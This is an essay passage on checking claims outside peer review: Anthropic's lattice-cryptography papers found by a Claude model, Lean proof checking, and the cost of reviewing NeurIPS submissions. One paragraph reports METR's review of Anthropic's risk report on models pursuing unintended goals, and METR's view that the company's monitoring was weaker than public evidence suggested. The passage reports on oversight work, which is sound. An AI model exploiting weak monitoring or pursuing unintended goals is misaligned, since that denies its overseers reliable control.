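Some claims get more thorough checking outside peer review than a conference could offer. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found about lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack. A panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, dated the same month, so its members had presumably seen the work in advance. They found that the attack does not break the two US standards based on lattices, but they expected the attack to improve.

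The proofs were also machine-checked in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, as The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). A small program verifies that each step of a Lean proof follows from the previous ones. This is far more reliable than a referee reading the proof, but it covers only the theorem as written in Lean. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. They also have to work out what the result means for systems in use, which the panel's assessment covered.

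In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of one section of Anthropic's risk report. The section said that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from the company's models pursuing unintended goals was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had also seen examples left out of the public version, which made it think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Conference reviewers don't normally see such material, and METR's review depended on Anthropic's willingness to share it.

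Different people do the checking or pay for it. Whoever makes a mathematical claim usually has to produce the Lean proof. METR relies mostly on donations and says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Governments pay for some checking because they depend on the result. The US standards agency, for example, did its own assessment of the lattice papers within days.

Such checks take too much time and money for ordinary papers. If a panel of five experts spent a week on each of the 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS 2026, it would take about 3,000 working years, compared with 92 for the conference's own reviews at two hours each. Lean could reduce the work for theory papers, but most machine learning papers report experiments, and checking those means getting the code and data and paying to run them again. Few researchers publish such replications. In 2024, TMLR published more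 than 900 papers and awarded 22 of its certifications for papers whose main purpose is to reproduce earlier results. Experts and funders mostly choose to check claims that could do serious damage if wrong, which the typical conference paper doesn't make.
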